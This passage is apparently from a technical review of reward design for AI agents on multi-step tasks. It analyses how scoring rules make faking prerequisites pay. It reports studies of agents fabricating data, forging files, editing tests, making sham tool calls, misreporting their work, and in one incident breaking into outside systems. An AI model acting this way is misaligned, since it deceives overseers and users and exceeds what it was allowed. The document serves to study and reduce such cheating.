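The dependency graph did not solve this last problem by itself. For a question that requires two facts, an agent that finds both has two-thirds of the potential before it answers. The Search-R1 agent trained on the graph credit and the final result peaked at 36.9% on unseen questions, but from step 330 onward it made three searches for every validation question and answered none correctly.

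Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward of 0.5 for an answer that the evidence supports. They also subtracted 0.8 if the agent never gave such an answer, and 0.3 for an unsupported one. Without the graph credit, these terms had the opposite effect, and the agent stopped searching and scored 24.6%. Only the combination beat GiGPO, and its lead almost disappeared when the graph credit was halved (39.7% against 39.5%).

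### Reliance on the annotator

The annotator makes many mistakes, even though it sees the final outcome and, for questions and mathematics, the correct answer. Reviewers checked 54 ALFWorld annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found major errors in 15% and minor ones in another 22%. When the same annotator read 1,000 failed rollouts twice, about two-thirds of the breaks it reported in one reading also appeared in the other, and its repairs were even less consistent.

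Annotation is fairly cheap, at about $40 for a 200-step run of the small ALFWorld model, and an 8-billion-parameter annotator trained to imitate the original worked about as well. But no model trained with DARS had more than 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks had subgoals that were easy to list. Office work often lacks such a list, and a larger agent may be better at misleading the annotator.

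### Penalties for empty steps

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) relies more on code to check an agent's progress. The agent first writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and writes the conditions that must hold at the end of each stage. Code checks the conditions it can decide, and a language model judges the rest.

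A step's reward starts from the result of the whole task, α, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The result of the step's stage, β, is also 1 or −1. The reward is α + 0.5β if the task succeeds and α + 0.2β if it fails:

| | Stage goal met | Stage goal not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Stage credit cannot give a step in a failed rollout more credit than an ordinary step in a successful one. It applies only when none or at least three-quarters of a group's rollouts succeed. In other groups, only the result of the whole task counts.

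Because a language model judges some of the conditions, an agent can try to satisfy them with steps that only look like work. For example, if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything. Code therefore checks for patterns such as a third identical command in a row, a command that does nothing, or a script that only prints fixed text. A step that matches gets at most −1, even in a successful rollout, and avoiding these patterns earns no bonus.

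In a short training run on software bugs, the agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified problems with these penalties and 49.4% without them. Without the penalties, it made 18.7% more tool calls, and repeated commands were 66.8% more common than in the untrained model. The penalties almost eliminated this repetition. A longer run raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 69.6% to 77.3%, so stage rewards can help models larger than those in the DARS experiments.

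The stage reward does not reduce credit for a stage when an earlier stage it depends on fails. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to generate legal chess moves using only text substitutions. Partway through training, the agent failed the stage for basic moves but still earned full credit for the later stage that removes moves leaving the king in check. That later stage also had a bug that made it miss checks from knights and pawns.

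In the sales forecast, run B could meet the goal for the cleaning stage by cleaning invented records, while run D could miss it because of an honest mistake. If every rollout in the group failed the overall task, training would favor run B's cleaning over run D's. The penalties for ritual steps would not prevent this, because a script that writes invented figures to a file changes something and needs to run only once.

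## Faked and skipped prerequisites

Most of the scores given for run B so far assume that the verifier detects the failed fetch. But a verifier will sometimes accept invented records as real, and the agent's gain from inventing them depends on how often that happens.

### What a fake is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the invented records pass the check on the fetch. If they pass, the whole task looks complete and the agent earns 1. If they fail, the agent earns what run B earned in the earlier tables. An agent that stops and reports the failure, as in run C, earns 0.2, or nothing under an all-or-nothing reward. With additive credit, the average gain from faking instead of stopping is therefore

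0.8(1 − *p*) + *p* − 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

The same calculation works for the other rules:

| Scoring rule | Gain from faking | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive partial credit | 0.6 + 0.2*p* | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| DARS discount with λ = 1 | 0.11 + 0.69*p* | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Prerequisite gate | 0.8*p* | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| All-or-nothing | *p* | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The choice of reward rule matters a great deal when the check catches nine fakes in ten. If it catches only one in ten, every rule gives the agent a strong incentive to fake. That incentive is strongest under the all-or-nothing reward, because an honest agent under that rule gets nothing for the software list either.

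None of these rules makes faking worse than stopping, and in group-relative training even a small gain can have a large effect. Suppose the login fails in all sixteen rollouts of a group, and the agent invents records in eight of them and stops in the other eight. With a gate and *p* = 0.1, all eight fakes fail in 43% of such groups, and the model learns nothing from them. At least one fake passes in the other 57%. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +3.87, while the eight honest rollouts and the seven detected fakes get −0.26 each.

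The trainer could subtract a penalty *k* for each detected fake, which changes the gain under the gate to 0.8*p* − *k*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 0.8, faking increases the expected reward only if more than half of fakes pass. At *p* = 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed 7.2 to deter faking, and it would also apply to honest work that the verifier mistakes for a fake.

An agent may also fake a prerequisite that it could have met. Suppose an honest attempt at the fetch succeeds with probability *q*, the later steps then go well, and the agent stops if the attempt fails. Under a gate or an all-or-nothing reward, faking earns more on average whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Under additive credit, an honest attempt needs more than the 75% chance of success calculated earlier to earn more than faking, even if the verifier catches every fake. So under any of these rules, agents have more reason to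 fake a step when it is harder to do honestly.

### Errors in the check

A gate removes the reward for the fakes it detects, so this approach depends on the gate's accuracy. *RoboStep* (2026) measured the effect of gate errors on a simulated robot that gets a reward for each step of a task, where the gate decides when a step is complete. The researchers added artificial errors to the gate and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Without errors, the robot succeeded 94.0% of the time on tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm tasks. Success fell to 66.0% when the gate wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps.

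After a false rejection, the robot stays on the same step and can try again, but after a false acceptance, it collects an unearned bonus and moves on permanently. The robot also gets its current step from the gate, so a false acceptance gives it the wrong step, which must account for some of the drop.

The robot did not choose where these errors fell, but an agent in training can learn which kinds of fake the verifier accepts and produce more of them. As a result, *p* may rise during training even if the verifier stays the same. It therefore makes sense to measure false acceptances on the current model's own attempts, as *RoboStep* recommends, and not only on a fixed set of examples.

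A stricter gate also penalizes more honest work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an auditor model to reduce the reward for responses that look like exploits. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. At first, making the gate stricter improved both honesty and usefulness. Past a certain point, it still reduced hacking but began to suppress genuine behavior too. The best level of strictness was higher for programming exploits than for flattery or padding, so a trainer probably has to tune it for each kind of fake.

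### Skipped steps in chained tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on skipped prerequisites. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents. The tasks included preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each kind of task has six steps, which the agents did separately and in chains of up to seven, where later steps need the files from earlier ones.

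A program searched each run's record for signs of exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

The most common exploit, at 31% of the total, was to make progress on later steps without doing the required earlier work. One agent, for example, had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy, but it skipped the training and made up plausible accuracy figures. The automatic check accepted them because it tested only whether the files existed and had the right format. A second check caught the fabrication by recalculating the figures on hidden data.

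In the chains, agents forged files even though the grader recalculates upstream results, so a forged file earns no credit. Thaman did not train the models on these tasks or tell them about the monitoring, so their behavior was not a response to the benchmark's scoring rule and presumably came from their earlier training.

Thaman also made harder versions of the steps, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these, up from 12. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. Here are six of them:

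| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

This fits the comparison of *p* and *q* above, since the honest work became harder and the exploits did not. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant by itself, but the pattern across the models is clear.

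The effect of chain length is less certain. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to length four, rose sharply to an average of 8.1% at length five, and then leveled off. If agents had cheated at a constant rate per step, the average would have kept rising, to about 11% at length seven. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. That is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the 8.1% corresponds to about five chains.

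### Two models with the same origin

Thaman also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero only by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap was similar for all four kinds of task. If each model attempted 240 separate steps and 35 chains, as the description of the tests suggests, V3 cheated about 2 times and R1-Zero about 38 times.

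R1-Zero cheated at a higher rate than V3, and within each of the other three companies, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates. This doesn't establish that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat, because V3 and R1-Zero differ in everything that happened after pretraining, and Thaman calls the comparison observational. V3's lower rate might come from its training on example answers, which R1-Zero never had.

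The comparison is even weaker evidence about partial credit. R1-Zero's training gave no separate credit for subgoals, so additive credit for later steps did not cause it to skip earlier ones.

### Recomputing upstream results

Thaman tested four ways to make the tasks harder to cheat on, first separately and then together:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or embedded codes that change from run to run | 5.2% |
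| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files outside the task | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents completed 82.8% of the tasks with all four protections and 83.2% without them, so the protections barely interfered with honest work. If each protection had removed an independent share of the exploits, the four together would have left about 1.3%, slightly more than they actually did. These tests used finished models. An agent in training would have many more attempts to find any remaining gaps.

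The grader can verify an upstream step by redoing it from the original inputs and comparing the result with the agent's. For exact matches, it can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. In one of Thaman's chains, the agent finds the time window of a fault, lists the requests that went wrong, and then looks up each request's record. The grader checks that the listed requests fall within that window and that each has the right record.

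In the sales forecast, the grader would query the database directly and compare the result with the agent's file. This check distinguishes Run B, which fails at the fetch, from Run D, which passes the fetch but fails at the cleaning because its result differs from a correctly cleaned file. All sixteen rollouts of a task can share one recomputed copy of the records, so the extra computation may be modest.

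Recomputing an upstream result requires a step with a known right answer, or a narrow range of them, so it works much better for sales records than for a literature review. An agent can also pass this check by copying the answer from a file it wasn't meant to use. Hiding a changing code in the inputs helps, because the code has to appear in every later file. For instance, a trainer could add a few specially marked transactions to a test copy of the sales database. An agent that invents its records would have almost no chance of reproducing them.

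A check that takes less work is to compare the agent's claims with what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues found that this catches invented values but largely misses wrong answers based on incomplete data, because those answers match what the agent received. If half of the sales records went missing during the download, only a comparison with the full database would reveal it.

### Tool calls for show

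An agent can also perform a prerequisite step without using its result. A research agent may search for evidence, ignore what it finds, and answer from memory or by guessing. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. A reward for correct answers in the right format can't detect it, because a lucky guess scores as high as a well-supported answer.

Ma and colleagues saw two signs of this in DeepResearcher, an agent that learns from this kind of reward. When they trained it with a larger set of tools, it came to use web search for 94.6% of its calls and hardly ever opened the pages it found. When they replaced the text of a tool's response with the word "content", the agent carried on as if it had found the information it was looking for. They report that this second behavior happened consistently, but they give one example and no rate.

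In their own method, every piece of evidence has an identifier. After each tool response, the agent has to state whether the response was helpful and, if so, cite the evidence it will use. The reward averages three parts:

- **Citations.** Each step gets +1 if the statement is well formed and the cited evidence exists, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The trainer changes the evidence at one step and measures how the agent's judgment changes.
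- **The answer.** This part combines the answer's correctness with a judge model's view of how well the cited evidence supports it. Early in training, support counts for more. Correctness takes over as the agent improves.

To test sensitivity when the agent has called a response helpful, the trainer replaces the cited text with unrelated text. The reward is

*q*₁ − *q*₂

where *q*₁ is the probability that the agent calls the real evidence helpful, and *q*₂ is the probability after the swap. If the probability falls from 90% to 20%, the agent earns 0.7. If it stays at 90%, the agent was not reading the evidence and earns nothing. When the agent has called a response unhelpful, the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability.

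This reward tests whether the agent's verdict on the evidence depends on the evidence, but not whether the final answer does. An agent could judge each search result accurately and still answer from memory. The reward for supported answers reduces the incentive to do this, but it can't detect an answer from memory that happens to agree with the evidence.

An agent that answers correctly without using any tool earns at most a third of the maximum reward, because it gets nothing for the first two parts. Verma recommends a stricter gate for such tasks that rewards only answers backed by real retrieval.

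On seven question sets, the agent trained with Proof-of-Use averaged 67.4% as scored by a judge model, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. Their scores for word overlap with the reference answers were 57.2 and 52.6. The Proof-of-Use agent also did better when a deliberately irrelevant tool was available. On one set of biomedical questions, adding that tool lowered its score from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

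The two agents differed in more than the reward, because Ma and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate research runs by GPT-5, a stronger model. Imitation without the new rewards scored much lower than the full method, so the reinforcement learning clearly helped. When they removed the reward for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed.

### How often current agents cheat

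Thaman's models are no longer current. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements for 20 newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures for four models from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
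|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, given that Faisal puts the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Some companies have evidently found ways to keep cheating rare, at least on tasks like these.

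The rates in the table also include runs in which an agent tampered with a scoring program or crossed a boundary to reach its goal. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. The share of runs with a faked or skipped prerequisite could therefore be much lower than these rates.

The software around a model can also lead to faked or skipped steps. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of their wrong answers. Much of this came from a flaw in the test software. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool started. One model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its normal interface. In training, a flaw like this would reward the model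 for skipping the call.

### Experiments on the scoring rule itself

These benchmarks test finished models, so they don't measure how a scoring rule changed a model's behavior. To measure that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rules for partial credit, keep everything else the same, and count how often each copy fakes a prerequisite. No published experiment appears to have done this for dependent steps. One obstacle is that common tests of tool use don't distinguish a fabricated answer from an honest report of failure, because neither contains the requested value (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026).

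The closest experiment, in *H²R* (2026), concerns mathematics. A right answer earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its process score, and a wrong answer earns nothing. *H²R* then weakens or removes this outcome gate. It counts a wrong answer as hacking if its process score is at least 3, where 4 earns the full bonus.

| Gate | Accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
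| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The direction of the results agrees with the arithmetic above, but the evidence is weak. The three accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the differences may be only two or three problems. The measure of hacking also includes honest attempts that were mostly correct before a mistake, like run D.

*ASTRA* (2026) varied only the reward for subtasks, keeping the starting model, data and training method the same. Its standard reward balances the share of required subtasks the agent solved with the number it solved per tool call. When the researchers rewarded only the number solved per call, the agent made far fewer calls, did worse on tasks with several steps, and eventually collapsed. Rewarding efficiency can thus teach an agent to skip steps it needs. However, the experiment measured tool use and did not count fabrication.

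Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of having a cheat accepted, though without any training. About 20,000 agents in 17 experiments could see a record of their teammates' submissions, and in some experiments Vaid changed only the label on a cheat in that record. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. Seeing a cheat in the record may affect agents quite differently from training, which makes a rejected fake less likely if it earns less than the group's average.

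## Rewards when a prerequisite cannot be met

Sometimes an agent has no legitimate way to meet a prerequisite. For example, it cannot legitimately get the sales records if the company has closed the agent's database account. The best it can do, as in run C, is update the software list, tell the user that the records are unavailable, and stop. Both an all-or-nothing reward and a prerequisite gate give this behavior the same score as an invented report that the verifier catches, and a much lower score than an invented report that the verifier accepts.

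To make honesty the better choice, the trainer can pay for the message itself, which none of the five subgoals covers.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose the trainer adds a bonus *h* for a true report that a prerequisite is out of reach, and subtracts a penalty *c* for each detected fake (the penalty *k* of the previous section). As before, *p* is the chance that a fake passes. Under a prerequisite gate, the honest report in run C earns 0.2 + *h*. A fake earns 1 if it passes and 0.2 − *c* if it doesn't, so its average is

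*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.2 − *c*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Reporting therefore earns more when

*h* > 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

For example, if half of all fakes pass and the penalty is 0.2, the right side is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. With a bonus of 0.4, the honest report earns 0.6, while a fake earns 0.5 on average. The table gives the value that the bonus must exceed in other cases:

| Chance that a fake passes | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.5 |
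|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | No bonus needed | No bonus needed |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A penalty provides most of the incentive not to fake steps if the verifier reliably catches fakes. If it misses most of them, the penalty rarely applies, so the bonus has to be almost as large as the reward for the four steps that the agent couldn't do. Under additive credit without a penalty, the bonus has to exceed 0.6 even if the verifier catches every fake.

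The bonus also changes what the model learns from a group in which the login always fails. In the previous section's example, eight of sixteen rollouts report the failure and eight invent the records, and one of the fakes passes. With a gate alone, each honest rollout gets an advantage of −0.26. A bonus of 0.3 raises this to +0.47 and lowers the advantage of each of the seven detected fakes to −0.94, although the fake that passed still gets +2.83. If no fake passes, a bonus of any size gives each honest report an advantage of +1 and each fake −1.

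### Bonuses that reward giving up

The same bonus can do harm if the trainer pays it without checking whether the report is true. On a task where the login works, the agent could claim that it doesn't and collect 0.2 + *h*. Suppose that an agent that fetches the records completes the task with probability *s*, and otherwise makes a cleaning mistake as in run D. An honest attempt then earns

*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) = 0.4 + 0.6*s*

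The false report earns more whenever *s* is below (*h* − 0.2)/0.6. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent gains by giving up on tasks it would complete less than 17% of the time. With a bonus of 0.7, the threshold is 83%. A trainer who uses a large bonus to make up for a weak verifier could therefore teach the agent to abandon tasks it can usually do.

The trainer decides which logins to block, so it can often check an agent's report that a login is blocked. If only true reports earn the bonus, a false report earns 0.2, less than the 0.4 for an honest attempt that goes wrong. An agent that always reports failure without trying would still earn the bonus on the impossible tasks. But if those tasks make up a tenth of the training set and the bonus adds 0.7 to the 0.2, this agent averages only 0.27.

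The trainer also has to define when a prerequisite cannot be met, because a login that fails once may work on the next try, or another tool may return the same records. In some of the training tasks in *Bench2Robust*, the agent can recover by trying again, and in others it has to switch tools. In the rest, Chen and colleagues block every way of meeting the prerequisite, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

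Chen and colleagues could have given a bonus only when every route was blocked, but they left it out because it might encourage agents to stop too soon. The advice to stop was in the prompt, and they don't claim that agents learned to stop from the reward. The unseen tasks they tested were all solvable, so the results don't show how often the trained model stops when it should.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

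Several researchers have tried to get honest reports from already trained models by changing the instructions or adding a way to report problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For instance, a test might pass only if a function returned 5 when the instructions said it should return 4. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent whose program passed must have cheated.

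On simple problems with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On tasks from real software projects, a similar change to the prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person. On the software projects, this option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell a little, so some agents presumably gave up on tasks they could have completed.

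In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, whereas Thaman found more cheating when the work was harder. The results are compatible because honest success is already impossible in *ImpossibleBench*, so extra difficulty can't make it less likely. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a complex project may take longer to understand, even for an agent that is only trying to cheat.

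Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty checks, such as ones that reject valid solutions. An agent counted as hacking if it wrote expected answers directly into its program or edited the tests. Each condition had 360 runs:

| What the agent received | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% |
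| A brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models never hacked. Of the 154 reports that agents filed, 153 identified the real defect. The agents solved about as many problems with both measures as without them (52.5% and 50.6%), so they were not simply giving up. The model that reported most often also worked longer in the runs where it filed a report.

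These problems had valid solutions, so an agent could report the faulty check and still finish its work, which run C can't do. The prompt accompanying the tool also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the tool.

The agents often noticed a problem without mentioning it to the user. Across all five conditions, their visible reasoning or code comments included a concern about the tests in 44% of runs, but their submitted answers included one in only 12%.

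### Packages that the agent could not obtain

In the experiment closest to the failed login, agents had to set up software that needed an unavailable package. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, built two projects whose tests required a package from a server that the agents couldn't use. One server was inside a company network, and the other required a security certificate that the agents didn't have. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests, so Matter counted every pass as fabrication.

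Matter borrowed the policy and the reporting tool from Gomez and adapted the strict prompt from *ImpossibleBench*. Each model had 16 runs per condition, eight on each project:

| What the agent received | Fabricated, Qwen3.5-Plus | Fabricated, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
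| Policy with an explicit rule against stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy with the explicit rule, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Strict prompt that forbids stand-ins | 3 | 0 |
| Strict prompt, reporting tool and automatic stop | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool alone had no effect, and neither model used it. The general policy forbade "mock or fake data" but didn't mention packages. Naming the forbidden behavior made a large difference.

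Under the strict prompt alone, Qwen mostly stopped fabricating, but in 13 runs it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. In the last condition, a run ended as soon as the agent filed a valid report, and 15 of Qwen's 16 runs ended this way. Matter did not test the strict prompt and the reporting tool without the automatic stop, so the effect of the stop itself is unknown. The samples are also small, and the differences between 3, 2 and 0 fabrications could easily be due to chance.

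Matter included a solvable project for comparison. The agents set it up correctly in every run and never reported a failure. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited to one project with documented setup steps.

Matter then added the strict prompt, the reporting tool and the stop to two existing setup programs, SetupX and Repo2Run, both running Qwen. In SetupX, fabrication fell from 15 of 16 runs to none once reporting was an ordinary tool call. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still ended in fabrication. Fabrication stopped only when Matter also replaced the program's main prompt and removed a reminder to get the tests to pass, which was repeated after every step.

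An agent's acknowledgment of a rule is weak evidence that the agent will follow it. In an earlier experiment, one agent noted that the rules forbade a stand-in package, then called writing one "the expected environment setup" and created it in the same step.

Matter, Gomez, and Zhong and colleagues changed prompts and tools but didn't train any models, so their results don't show how a bonus would affect training. The results do suggest a problem, though. If all sixteen rollouts in a group fabricate the package, none earns the honesty bonus, so its size makes no difference.

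Honest stops may be rare in other tasks too. Gomez cites *Agentic Abstention* by Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), in which most of the 13 models tested stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have. A trainer could start with an explicit rule and a reporting tool so that some rollouts contain honest reports to reward. The trainer could later remove the rule, as trainers do with hints.

### Training on impossible tasks

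Some trainers reward models for declining to call a tool. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz and colleagues included 1,122 requests for which the right response uses no tool, about 8% of their training examples. The model earns a reward of 1 on these requests if it makes no tool calls and 0 otherwise.

After training, all four models did better on tasks with a missing tool. The largest gain was from 14.0% to 29.0%, and the smallest was from 31.5% to 32.0%. Three of the four also improved on ordinary tasks, so the reward doesn't seem to have made them give up more often. However, the gains come from the whole method, which combined the reward with 1,500 examples of handling missing tools through clarification.

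This reward is easy to check, but it doesn't require honesty, because a model that calls no tool and invents an answer also earns 1. It would also be wrong for the sales forecast, where the agent can find out that the login fails only by trying it and still has a software list to update.

OpenAI trained a model on tasks much closer to run C. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. There were three kinds of task:

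- programming tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made to return errors
- requests with an essential part missing, such as a question about an image that the user hadn't attached

OpenAI then measured how often the model's answers misrepresented its reasoning or what it had done:

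| Test | o3 (earlier model) | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large drops on tests that resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public test with unanswerable questions, the share of those questions that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The two models differ in far more than this reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement the reward caused. The tests also don't measure how often the model gives up on a task it could have done.

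Even after the training, GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the contradictory software tasks in *ImpossibleBench* when it had no way to flag them for a person. Adding that option reduced its cheating, but it helped the older o3 almost as much, so the new training probably doesn't explain the drop.

OpenAI repeated the deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added one for unnecessary requests for confirmation, a possible side effect of rewarding a model for stopping to ask.

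In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely.

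Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misreported its programming work four times as often as Astra. Sol also failed ten times as often to admit that its search tool was unavailable. In another test, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard or impossible security tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, so these results don't isolate the effect of rewarding honest reports.

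Explicit limits still affect Astra's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited it.

Anthropic's models have shown a similar pattern. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on impossible programming problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

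Models may also recognize that a task is deliberately impossible. In the test with the planted shortcut, OpenAI found that Astra often considered this possibility in its reasoning. A model could learn to report failure honestly when a task looks like a test and still invent records when a real login fails. Matter encountered a simpler version of this problem when an agent remarked that one of the projects looked like a test setup, and it made the projects more realistic in response. Blocked logins in training therefore need to resemble failures in ordinary work. Some should be temporary, so that the agent has to investigate before it reports.
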